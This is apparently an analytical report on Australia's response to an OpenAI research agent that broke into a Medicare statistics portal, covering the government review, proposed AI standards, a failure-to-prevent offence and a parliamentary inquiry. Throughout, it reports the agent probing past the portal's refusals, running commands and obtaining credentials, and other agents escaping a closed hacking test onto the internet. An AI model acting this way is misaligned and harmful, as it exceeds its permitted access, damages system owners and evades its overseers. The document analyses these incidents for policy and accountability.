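The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. It published the terms on 24 September, the day Australians learned of the breach, and the recommendations less than seven weeks later. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists five subjects for recommendations:

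- how and when organisations should report AI-driven cyber incidents, weaknesses that AI finds, and cyber-related AI safety incidents;
- who in government does what during such an incident, and how they share information and alert their superiors;
- what AI companies should have to tell the government, and how they should cooperate;
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement do enough to deter such incidents;
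- how agencies can strengthen their networks against weaknesses involving AI.

The fourth subject is whether the law is adequate, not whether OpenAI broke it. The terms also do not mention referring the company to the police, although Anthony Albanese had wanted advice on that.

PM&C worked on the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post, adds the Office of AI. These bodies held most of the government's records, which must have made the review quicker, but Services Australia was also helping to review its own mistakes. The Attorney-General's Department and the police were not on the list, so it isn't surprising that the reviewers handed the criminal-law questions to them.

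The government has kept the findings secret, which makes it hard to judge what ministers say about them. Information Age reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, claimed the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* gives nearly the opposite impression, that the review followed findings of poor security at the agency. HeadTopics, which uses AI to rewrite other outlets' stories, doesn't say who made those findings and may have meant the earlier audits.

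Marles is the better source on what the report contains, since he could presumably read it, but he also had an obvious reason to reassure people. His confidence is hard to reconcile with ASD's survey, in which only 22 per cent of government bodies reached the required level of security in 2025.

### What the government accepted

The government said it had accepted all 18 recommendations and begun to implement them. The effect depends on how the recommendations are worded. The one on incident reporting creates no new duty and has no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* was much less careful with the wording. The table compares four of the recommendations with public descriptions of them.

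| Subject | What the reviewers recommended | How others described it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from AI companies | The government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" | Albanese: the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting" |
| Protection for those who report | Explore options such as rules like the existing limited-use protections | HeadTopics: companies "are expected to receive some protection from penalties" |
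| Criminal law | Departments should "consider options to reform the criminal law" | HeadTopics: "the creation of a criminal offence" |
| AI companies' work in Australia | Encourage companies to set up research, training and safety work | HeadTopics: "local datacenter investment requirements" |

Accepting the recommendation to consider a failure-to-prevent offence commits the government only to studying the idea, and it could still decide against it. Albanese described this accurately when he told reporters that the recommendations included "consideration of reforming criminal law", according to The Standard.

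He was less accurate about reporting, but this matters less because he announced a separate plan that day to make reporting compulsory. The ministers went further than their reviewers on reporting, but not on limited-use protections, which restrict how authorities may use what an organisation tells them about an incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, noted that the announcement of the new law did not mention such protections. HeadTopics was therefore describing protections the government had agreed to explore but not to provide.

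The mistake about data centres is the most serious of the four. Encouraging a company to invest is different from requiring it to. Marles called engagement with frontier AI companies one of the review's central recommendations, and argued that Australia could not avoid the technology if it wanted a say in it. Local data centres might also keep AI services available if a war or diplomatic dispute cut off access to those overseas. None of this would have stopped the Medicare breach, which an agent in California carried out over the internet.

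PM&C said the review would also inform Australia's work on common global standards for reporting AI safety incidents. Common standards would be useful in a case like this one, since OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organisations around the world. If each country required a different form by a different deadline, a developer might spend the first days after an incident on paperwork instead of warning people.

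### Old systems on the internet

The reviewers wanted fewer government systems reachable from the internet and stronger basic defences, according to EconoTimes. HeadTopics reported that the government would push agencies to shut down or segregate systems that don't need a connection. Segregating a system cuts it off from an agency's other computers, so an intruder who gets into one can't easily move to the next.

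This addresses a real failure, because the Medicare portal was an ageing system that anyone on the internet could reach. But the Department of Home Affairs' June advisory had already covered replacing or isolating legacy technology, as Digital Watch reported, and agencies mostly said they still had old systems because they lacked money or a workable replacement. Neither EconoTimes nor HeadTopics mentions new money for replacing those systems.

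The test of whether a system "needs" to be online may also be too easy to pass. A public statistics service needs a connection, so Services Australia could have kept the portal under such a rule. A more useful test is whether the public needs that particular server. The public didn't need this one, because data.gov.au could host the same tables. After the breach, the minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for them to be moved there.

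It is unclear how much segregation would have helped. Information Age described the portal as standalone, which suggests that the agent could not have reached other systems from it. However, EconoTimes reported that, according to Services Australia, the agent wrote files to an "internal server". iTnews also reported in a headline that the agent had obtained credentials. If those credentials worked on other systems, separating the portal from those systems would have mattered a good deal.

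Home Affairs has taken a more definite step by ordering a government-wide stocktake of legacy systems, as iTnews reported after the Medicare breach (*Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*). The six-month deadline makes it possible to check whether agencies have finished. The stocktake would also help Services Australia, whose registers of critical systems and data were incomplete when the audit office examined them in 2024.

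The order is still a little discouraging, because Home Affairs had already told agencies in July 2024 to identify their vulnerable technologies. If they had all done so properly, the government would probably not need six months to find out what old systems it has. After it has a list, somebody must decide which systems to close and pay to replace the rest.

The recommendation on basic defences has the same weakness. Agencies have had to reach Level 2 of ASD's Essential Eight since 2022, and most still fall short. The reviewers could have recommended a consequence for agencies that miss the standard, such as naming them publicly once they had fixed the worst gaps, but the press accounts describe no such recommendation.

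### The inbox and the chain of command

According to HeadTopics, the government will clarify when agencies must report weaknesses and incidents, and to whom. HeadTopics links the change to the four days Services Australia took to investigate OpenAI's warning and report it to ASD. That was less than half of the nine days the warning took to reach the prime minister's office, so a rule covering only that step would leave most of the delay in place.

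A useful rule would need separate deadlines for reading messages to the inbox, checking a serious claim, telling ASD, and telling ministers. It should also let security staff take a minor site offline without waiting for executives to meet. Services Australia had already agreed to some of these deadlines after the 2024 audit.

How officials measure seriousness is a harder problem. If a new rule requires agencies to alert ministers quickly about high-impact incidents, officials could follow it and still treat another breach rated "low" as routine. The rule would work better if it depended on the type of event. It could, for example, require agencies to tell ASD and the AI Safety Institute within hours whenever an outsider's AI agent runs commands on a government server, even if the damage looks trivial.

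Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, gave the best argument for acting quickly. According to HeadTopics, he said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a weakness after someone detected it, and that with AI the gap had shrunk to about ten hours. The story gives no source for these figures, and an average like this depends heavily on which weaknesses it includes. But if ten hours is even roughly right, OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times as long as an attacker might need.

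Better rules inside government, however, could have cut at most the last 14 of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement, even if Services Australia and every minister had responded perfectly.

OpenAI's unclear email was also part of the problem. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian Australia story reporting that OpenAI used AI to help write the email. That is fine in principle, but a person at the company should have made sure the first sentence told the agency that it had been hacked, and by whom.

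### AI knowledge inside government

The reviewers recommended AI training for agency staff, which could have helped a little in September. Someone who knew how agents work might have read that "an OpenAI model identified a way" to control the server and realised that the model had taken control of it. This recommendation, too, is less new than it looks, because the July edition of the government's security framework already included AI training.

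The AI Safety Institute was the obvious body to ask why an agent would break into a statistics site, yet nobody told it about the breach for nine days. According to EconoTimes, the reviewers proposed that the institute consider what capacity it needs for technical research and for evaluating AI. That could make the institute larger, but it would not make agencies more likely to tell it about a breach.

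More capacity would still be useful. The Straits Times reported calls in September for more money and staff for both the institute and the Office of AI. Rebecca Johnson, the University of Sydney expert, told the paper that testers should check an agent's methods as well as whether it completes its task. For example, a tester who checked only the Medicare agent's final answer about skin medicines might have given it a perfect score.

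One recommendation is for agencies in charge of national crisis plans to work out how AI could change the dangers those plans cover, and to report proposed changes to the plans by the end of 2026. It is meant to prepare for something much worse than the Medicare breach.

### Websites taken offline in October

In October, while the review was still under way, agencies responded to a different threat by taking several government websites offline and patching them urgently, according to Information Age. International security researchers had used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language.

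A weakness in a programming language can affect every site written in that language, and an attacker who learns of the weakness can search the internet for those sites. Closing them until the weakness is fixed is sensible and matches the Australian Signals Directorate's July advice that boards should accept brief outages.

The agencies' response in October looks much better than Services Australia's in September, partly because the October warning was easier to recognise as genuine. It came from researchers who had found a problem affecting many organisations, whereas in September Services Australia alone received an email from a company that was not a known source of bug reports. The October closures show that agencies can act quickly once they recognise a threat, but in the Medicare case the agency failed to recognise one.

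Burke wants the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before others do. The October discovery is good evidence that this can work. Using AI this way would also reveal many more weaknesses for agencies to fix, and some agencies already can't keep up with their patches.

### The six obligations

In July, before the government knew about the breach, Albanese announced that he would legislate national AI standards for AI companies and data centres. The breach gave him a strong example and probably influenced the details of the standards. On 10 November he and three other ministers set out six obligations for the AI Standards. According to Piper Alderman, each reflects an early recommendation that the Joint Select Committee had sent him in October.

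| A frontier AI company would have to | How this bears on the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | OpenAI ran the agent without its full set of safeguards |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Staff had seen other agents get past their limits in May |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Outside testers might have noticed how the model reacts to a refusal |
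| Notify the Australian Government of incidents rapidly | OpenAI waited 29 days after finding the breach |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Outsiders could have compared OpenAI's practice with its promises |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | No direct effect |

The first obligation could be the most important of the six for this kind of breach. Better controls might have stopped the agent at the portal's first refusal, or at least set off an alert in June, whereas a reporting duty applies only after a company finds an incident. The words "every stage" also suggest the government means to cover models before release, although the bill will have to make that clear.

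A journalist asked Albanese whether the June breach would have broken the new law, and he did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. He could hardly have given a firm answer, because the ministers had not defined a "serious risk" or an "incident". An incident law that copied California's high threshold for harm would not cover the Medicare breach.

The European Union and California already had laws in force for large AI developers, so Albanese's description of Australia as a first mover was somewhat overstated. Australia would still be early in requiring that breaches as minor as this one be reported to a national government, if Parliament creates that duty.

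### The regulator and the AI Safety Institute

The government has proposed a new "targeted" regulator to enforce the obligations, with the power to seek or impose significant penalties. The regulator will need a statute before it can fine anyone. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) incorrectly reported that the government had already established it.

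It isn't settled who would test the models. The Standard reported that the regulator would conduct independent evaluations, whereas Information Age reported that the AI Safety Institute would do the safety assessments. Piper Alderman describes the regulator as the enforcer and the institute as the source of technical expertise. That is probably closest to what the government intends, because the institute already employs people who test models.

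One argument for keeping the institute separate from the regulator is that engineers at an AI company may talk more openly to scientists than to officials who can fine them. But the institute has so far relied on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, and a legal duty to allow evaluation would give it a much stronger position. The arrangement could go wrong if the institute finds a serious problem and is unsure whether it may tell the regulator.

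### What the bill has to settle

The government announced the plan without a draft bill. HeadTopics reported that cabinet had approved it only that morning, and journalists could not read the details before questioning Albanese. Piper Alderman expected more information after consultation. The government would publish further details of the AI Standards by the end of 2026, according to Information Age, but the standards would not bind OpenAI until Parliament passed a law.

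The scope of the law is the largest gap. Ministers described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but a company cannot tell from that description whether the law applies to it. Piper Alderman suggests that the test could be the amount of computing used in training, a model's abilities, or the company's revenue. Each option has problems. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how an agent behaves, and a test based on ability requires somebody to evaluate the model first.

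The obligations would also apply only to companies that "wish to operate in Australia". OpenAI has an office and many customers there, so it would have good reason to comply. A foreign developer with no Australian business might have no such reason, yet its agents could reach an Australian website just as easily.

Nobody has said how large the "significant penalties" would be, or whether directors could be personally liable. California's maximum of US$1 million per violation would be a poor model, since OpenAI was spending that much every two days searching its old records. The EU's maximum, which rises with a company's worldwide turnover, would cost a company of that size much more.

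The word "rapidly" is just as vague. The companies need to know whether it means within a day or within a fortnight, and whether the time is counted from when software flags a suspicious run or from when an employee confirms that an agent broke in.

### Responses to the announcement

The Coalition, the main opposition, welcomed the safeguards. Its cyber security spokesman, Aaron Violi, said it was working constructively on measures that would protect Australians without stifling innovation, according to HeadTopics. This suggests that some version of the law could pass with bipartisan support, although the Coalition could still object once it sees what the duties would cost.

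OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation and was studying the proposals, as So reported. Like Anthropic, it had already welcomed the idea of a reporting duty. It is easy for a company to support a law with no definitions, so its lobbying on thresholds and access to models will reveal more about its position. Government sources would not tell reporters whether ministers had consulted the companies beforehand.

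The Australian Computer Society (ACS), which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, was worried about staffing. It wanted the government to set clear requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked. The society has an interest in the answer, since its members might do the work. But the question is a good one, because the people best able to test a frontier model can usually earn far more at the company that built it.

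Justin Allen, of the security company Huntress, thought Australia deserved credit for moving early. In his view, rapid reporting, outside testing and published frameworks are no more than people already expect of a well-run organisation. If he is right, the six obligations should not greatly burden companies the size of OpenAI.

Toby Walsh, the University of New South Wales researcher who had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, doubted that fines would work. He said AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. His objection is strong against a fixed maximum fine like California's, but less so against a fine set as a percentage of turnover, which grows with the company.

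HeadTopics raises the opposite worry, arguing that threatening to imprison executives could discourage companies from approving data centres in Australia. This objection applies to Walsh's proposal, but the government hasn't made that threat. The failure-to-prevent offence that the reviewers described would apply to companies, and the ministers have left open whether directors would be liable.

Copyright seems to be a bigger obstacle to investment than safety law. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, called existing copyright licensing arrangements the first barrier to training models in Australia. She supported the safety standards, but thought the regulator would be effective only if the country joined the supply chain for frontier AI by attracting the computing power used for training.

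Australia's strongest leverage over OpenAI is control over access to Australian customers, which it already has. Officials can inspect a data centre in Sydney more easily than one in Texas, but large data centres could also weaken the regulator, because a government that has worked hard to attract an investment may be slow to punish the investor. New data centres also face widespread protests in Australia, according to HeadTopics.

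The plan would also give the state considerable new power over private companies. Piper Alderman expects companies to object to opening their proprietary models and commercially sensitive information to evaluators. Part of the objection is about security, since a regulator that collects details of unreleased models and their weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. The government could address this by letting evaluators work on company premises and take away only their results. The public would still need to see enough of those results to judge whether the regulator was doing its job, but none of the six obligations requires the regulator or the institute to publish what they find.

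## A proposed offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model

In recommendation 8 of the rapid review, the reviewers asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider changing the criminal law, in consultation with the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. Information Age quotes the two options they suggested:

- criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance";
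- a separate "failure to prevent" offence, for a company that develops an AI model which "engages in harmful conduct" and that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The government could create one offence or both, because the reviewers joined the options with "and/or", according to Bot Mutiny. It could also create neither, since it has agreed only to study them. HeadTopics expected slow progress, if any, because several agencies are involved. That is plausible, given that Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery took effect in September 2024, almost seven years after a government first put it to Parliament.

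The non-compliance offence would depend on the planned AI Standards, which don't exist yet. It could apply before any harm occurred, for example to a developer that deliberately switched off legally required monitoring. The failure-to-prevent offence would apply only after a model had done something harmful. It would remove the main obstacle to charging OpenAI under the present law, which is having to show that someone at the company intended or knew about the harm.

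### The offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud

Britain created the best-known offence of this type in its Bribery Act 2010. Suppose a company's sales agent bribes an official to win the company a contract. The prosecutor must prove that the agent paid the bribe, was connected to the company and intended to win business for it. The agent does not have to be convicted first, and the prosecutor does not have to show that a director knew. If the prosecutor proves the three elements, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

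| Offence | Trigger | What excuses the company | Who must prove it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bribery, since July 2011 | An associated person pays a bribe to win the company business or an advantage | Adequate procedures | The company | Unlimited fine |
| UK tax evasion, since September 2017 | An associated person criminally helps someone evade tax | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | The company | Unlimited fine |
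| UK fraud, since September 2025, for large organisations | An associated person commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | The company | Unlimited fine |
| Australian foreign bribery, since September 2024 | An associate bribes a foreign official for the company's profit or gain | Adequate procedures | The company | About A$33 million or three times the benefit, whichever is higher; if a court can't value the benefit, 10% of annual turnover replaces the second figure |
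| AI option in recommendation 8 | A company's model engages in harmful conduct | Reasonable steps | Probably the prosecutor | Undecided |

Under the existing offences, the company has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. The reviewers instead described the failure to take reasonable steps as part of the proposed offence. If Parliament kept that wording, the prosecutor would normally have to prove the failure beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence that is mostly on the developer's computers.

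A good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows what safeguards it used and can produce the records. But a jury might then convict a company that was probably careless, without being sure that it was. Parliament accepted that risk for foreign bribery, where the prosecutor must at least prove that someone else committed a serious crime.

Prosecutors have used these offences sparingly. The British bribery offence has led to only a handful of convictions. Prosecutors have settled several other cases through deferred prosecution agreements, in which they suspend the charges while the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Under one such agreement, Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay British authorities nearly €1 billion. The first charge under the tax offence came in August 2025, almost eight years after the offence took effect. The British fraud offence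 and the Australian bribery offence cover only recent conduct, and neither has led to a publicly known conviction.

The offences are mainly meant to make companies install controls, so these numbers don't show that the offences have failed. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 thought the bribery offence had worked well in getting companies to do this. The effect is hard to measure, however, because nobody can count the bribes that companies prevented.

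### Defining "harmful conduct"

All four existing offences depend on a person committing a crime. An AI model can't commit one, so Parliament would need to define what the model must do before its developer can be guilty. Without a definition, "harmful conduct" might include a chatbot giving bad medical advice or insulting someone, which are very different problems from breaking into a computer system.

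One option is for the offence to cover anything an AI model does that would be a crime if a person did it. The Australian bribery offence uses a similar test for bribes paid abroad, which is whether the conduct would have been an offence in Australia. But most crimes require a state of mind, so a court would have to ignore that requirement or imagine a person with the necessary intention and knowledge. If the court ignored it, an agent that followed a public link to a page the owner had meant to keep private might count as an intruder. The developer would then have to rely on having taken reasonable steps.

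Parliament could instead define harm by its results, such as death, injury or a large financial loss. This is clearer, but the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. A list of prohibited acts would cover the breach if it included unauthorised access to a computer, but agents may cause trouble in ways nobody thought to list. The Anthropic model that filled in American visa applications, for instance, used a public form and did not break into anything.

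A short list that Parliament could extend seems the most workable. Developers would know which acts to prevent, and the list would cover a break-in even if the intruder took nothing valuable.

The offence would also need to define the company's connection to the model. In the existing offences, the wrongdoer usually acts for the company's benefit. The reviewers' wording requires only that the company be responsible for developing the model. A criminal who manipulated a public model into attacking a bank could therefore expose the model's developer to prosecution. So could someone who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer might escape conviction if it had done what it reasonably could before release, but it would still face an investigation over somebody else's crime.

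The wording would also leave out companies that use models made by others. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Angela Colantuono, who runs SAP's business in Australia and New Zealand, argued that the framework would have its greatest practical effect on AI already running inside businesses and agencies. If a hospital gave an agent far too much access to its systems, the hospital might be more at fault than the developer, but the offence would not apply to the hospital. Responsibility would have been simple to assign in the Medicare case because OpenAI both developed and ran the model.

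### What a developer could reasonably do

British guidance on the fraud offence tells organisations to assess their risks, adopt proportionate procedures, train staff and check that the procedures work. Senior managers should take part. Much of this would suit an AI developer, but the guidance assumes that any wrongdoers will be people, who can read a policy and fear losing their jobs.

A developer has more control over its model than most employers have over a sales agent in another country. It trains the model, chooses its tools and can record every instruction it sends. But the developer may be unable to predict what the model will do when a task becomes difficult. Technical limits and monitoring are therefore better evidence of reasonable steps than a written instruction to behave lawfully.

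For a research agent like the one in the Medicare case, reasonable steps might include:

- blocking requests that try to run commands on someone else's server;
- pausing a run when the agent meets repeated refusals and starts probing for a way around them;
- checking runs automatically while they are under way, with a named person responsible for answering alerts;
- testing how the agent behaves after a refusal, as well as whether it finds the right answer;
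- searching old logs for similar behaviour after any serious incident.

The Australian Signals Directorate has given similar advice to organisations that adopt agents for cyber defence. It recommends isolating agents and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. A developer usually knows more about a model's failures than its customers do, so a court could reasonably expect at least as much care from the developer.

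Australian law already uses the phrase "reasonable steps". Gizmodo Australia's *Medibank heads to Court over Data Breach* (2024) reported that the privacy regulator had sued Medibank, a health insurer, for failing to take such steps to protect its customers' information. The regulator based its case on Medibank's size and resources, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and the risk of serious harm. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million in civil penalties, partly for failing to protect patients' records. By the same reasoning, a court would expect a great deal of OpenAI, which has far more money and expertise than either company.

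Workplace safety law has a more detailed test. Employers in most of Australia must do what is "reasonably practicable" to keep people safe. That depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the employer knows or should know about it, and what precautions are available. A court considers cost last, and cost excuses the employer only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This would be a fairly demanding standard for AI tests, since a developer could not avoid checking its agents merely because the checks slowed its research.

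The government has also promised a "digital duty of care", which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor member and former AI entrepreneur, wants it to cover AI companies, according to Dundas Lawyers. The firm describes it as a duty to protect Australians from harm that results from using a company's platform. An internal test like OpenAI's has no outside users, so the duty might not apply to it.

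The six obligations in the planned AI Standards could provide a clearer benchmark. If the law made compliance a complete defence, developers would know what to do, but they would have little reason to do more when the standards fell behind the technology. It would probably be better for courts to treat compliance as strong evidence that a developer had acted reasonably.

Even good controls will sometimes fail when a company runs billions of tests. If agents attempt 5,000 break-ins and a filter stops 99.9 per cent of them, five will still succeed. A jury would hear in detail about one of the five and very little about the 4,995 that the filter stopped. Liability should therefore depend on whether the filter was a reasonable precaution before the breach, and whether the company had another way to catch break-ins that the filter missed.

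### The Medicare breach under such an offence

If the offence had been in force when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and had covered unauthorised access to computers, the prosecutor could have proved the harmful conduct fairly easily using OpenAI's email to Services Australia. If the offence had instead required injury or serious damage, the case would have failed immediately.

The rest of the case would depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. If the company had never seen an agent get around a limit, it could argue that nobody would expect a question about skin medicines to end in a break-in. The prosecutor's best reply would be that OpenAI used fuller safeguards for its public products but not for this model. That argument would work only if one of the missing safeguards would probably have stopped the agent or raised an alarm. On these facts, OpenAI would have a good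 chance of acquittal.

OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet from a closed hacking test on 26 May, a little over three weeks before the Medicare breach. The prosecutor could argue that the company then knew its agents might ignore their limits and should have watched all of them more closely. OpenAI could answer that a different team had been running a different kind of test, and that it needed more than three weeks to apply the lesson everywhere. A jury could reasonably decide either way.

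A similar breach in December 2026 would be much harder to defend, because OpenAI had found many other incidents by then. If it had kept running research agents with the same controls as in June, it would probably be guilty. If it had installed the controls it described to Parliament in October, the court would have to examine whether they worked and whether staff had used them properly.

In *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, Edison expects prosecutors to need evidence that a company neglected reasonable precautions, ignored warning signs or broke a clearly defined duty. Under this standard, a developer would have some room for an honest mistake, but much less for repeating it.

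OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia about the break-in would not have helped prove the failure-to-prevent offence, because the break-in was already over. A delay like that would fall under the non-compliance offence if the AI Standards set a reporting deadline and a company deliberately ignored it.

### The dispute over criminal penalties

Toby Walsh said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." His university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, so he had no obvious commercial reason to criticise the company harshly. He also doubts that fines can deter such wealthy companies.

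Higher fines are part of the answer. For a company with annual turnover of A$50 billion, a fine of 10 per cent of turnover would be A$5 billion, while the maximum under the present restricted-data offence is roughly A$200,000. Parliament would have to decide whether to count worldwide or only Australian turnover. If A$1 billion of the company's sales were in Australia, a fine based on those sales would be at most A$100 million.

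Walsh also wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, but the failure-to-prevent offence the reviewers described would not achieve that. A company can't go to prison, so a conviction would lead to another fine, though with more public disgrace than a civil penalty. To imprison an executive, Parliament would need a separate offence or a rule extending this one to individuals. That would be fair for an executive who knew about repeated break-ins and refused to allow better controls, but much less fair for a manager whom nobody had told about them.

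Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties would be "much more useful". He told Dynamic Business that workplace safety law punishes unreasonable conduct with civil penalties and can bring criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety. Workplace law is stricter than this, because ordinary breaches of the main safety duties are usually crimes too. But his suggestion is sensible for AI, because a regulator could deal with most failures quickly, on the lower civil standard of proof, and leave police and prosecutors to handle the few cases in which a company knew of the danger and did nothing.

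Other lawyers worry about AI models' unpredictable behaviour. Taylor reported that Avinash Singh questioned whether criminal law is equipped to hold companies accountable for it, and Michael Duffy of Monash University expects it to be difficult to prove fault and work out which harms were foreseeable. A reasonable-steps test would partly address these concerns, since a developer would not be guilty of harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. But the test doesn't tell engineers which precautions to take, so the government would have to publish detailed guidance before the offence took effect, as it did for foreign bribery.

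The threat of prosecution might also discourage companies from reporting breaches. Skansen Interiors, a small British refurbishment company, discovered suspicious payments, reported itself to the authorities and cooperated with them. In 2018 a jury still convicted it of failing to prevent bribery. The company had by then stopped trading, and the judge imposed no punishment. An AI developer's lawyers could cite the case when advising it to disclose as little as possible about a breach.

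Under a Joint Select Committee proposal, regulators could not use companies' mandatory incident reports to penalise them, but could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). That would reassure a company facing civil penalties. For a criminal offence, the law would also have to specify what police and prosecutors may do with a report. A company that hides a breach should get no protection, so that concealment is riskier than reporting.

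Developers might also respond to the offence by testing less, particularly for hacking, where testers often switch safeguards off on purpose. Dangerous abilities could then go unnoticed until release. But a company that released a model without testing it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. The law could also explicitly allow developers to lower one safeguard for a test if they strengthen the others, for example by properly isolating the machines. If developers ran fewer hacking tests with poorly controlled internet access, that would be a benefit.

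The weakest objection is probably that the offence would deter investment, at least if it applied only to companies. TimesLIVE reported that, when news of the Medicare breach appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in proposed data centres that still needed government clearance, so both had a lot at stake in Australia. But the offence would presumably cover harm in Australia wherever the model ran, so a developer could not avoid it by building its data centre elsewhere. Some investors might still hesitate, because a company with large Australian assets would be easier to fine.

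Ministers may worry more about the reaction in Washington, since American officials have already attacked Australia's rules for social media companies. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the government either did not expect a backlash over AI or had decided that public concern at home made the risk worthwhile.

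## The parliamentary inquiry and rules for reporting incidents

Authorities can penalise only the breaches they know about, and Australia knew about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. In October 2026 the Joint Select Committee asked the company why it had taken so long to report it. By late November the committee had recommended deadlines for such reports and limits on how regulators could use them to punish the companies that submit them.

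A reporting deadline is fairly easy to write, but it helps only if the law defines an incident broadly enough to include a break-in that does little damage. The foreign laws passed so far are poor models for such a definition.

### The hearing of 6 October

The committee's 12 members met at the New South Wales Parliament in Sydney. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Members therefore could not ask Altman there whether he had known of the breach when he met Richard Marles in early September.

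Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, he testified that staff chose a general inbox because they had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties". That explains why nobody wrote to a minister, but not why the technical staff waited 29 days.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had since changed its practice. It would notify an affected organisation even before it fully understood what had happened, and then send regular updates. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training, with an alarm for any model that used the internet improperly, so that staff could stop the training, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

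Another hack, in New South Wales, had just tested the new system. OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours, much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. But KBC describes a successful hack, so the system seems to have brought a faster warning without keeping the agent out.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face breach and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Information Age quoted him as saying that if the company did find any, it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

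The committee could not verify any of this by asking questions. It could have ordered the companies to produce records, but it would have needed people able to read them. A search of old transcripts also finds only the behaviour its designers thought to look for. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the Medicare breach for 54 days. No outsider has publicly checked Anthropic's search, and Orr promised quick notice of a situation that, by his account, had never arisen in Australia. In the American visa case, the public heard what Anthropic's model had done only in October, although it is unclear when the company found out.

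Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had "substantially increased" the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended, to a "low double-digit percentage". The remarks reported by Information Age do not include the previous share, so the size of the increase is unclear.

The companies and the committee largely agreed on mandatory reporting. Kwon wanted a legal framework because it would set out "clear expectations", whereas OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard. This is a believable reason for a company to want regulation, though a common rule would also require its competitors to make the same embarrassing disclosures.

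### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 12 October, six days after the hearing, the committee sent Anthony Albanese a letter of early advice, signed by its two chairs, Labor's Jo Briskey and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam. The committee recommended that frontier developers track incidents, report them promptly and meet clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises an ABC report. It also called for independent experts inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents, and for an immediate review of how well the government protects its own data.

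According to UA.News' summary, the reporting duty applies to developers that deploy models and agents in Australia. OpenAI deploys models there, so the duty would cover it as a company. But if the final law applied the duty to individual models rather than companies, it would not cover an experimental model that ran in California and had no customers.

A dispute over the letter's independence began almost immediately. Senator David Pocock, an independent, said the prime minister's office had checked a copy before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the marked-up pages, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content (*‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted*, The Queenslander, 2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently.

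The mark-ups are good evidence that the office saw a draft, but they don't show that it changed the advice. Pocock himself complained that the chair had no time to consider changes. The dispute matters mainly because ministers said in November that their planned law aligned with the committee's recommendations, and that agreement means less if the prime minister's staff had already commented on them.

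The idea of a reporting duty predated the letter. A newsletter post by cmwlsn (2026), *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, noted on 18 September that the government's proposed national standards could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. The prime minister's office did not learn of the Medicare breach until the next day. The breach gave ministers a much better argument for a policy they already had.

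### The final report

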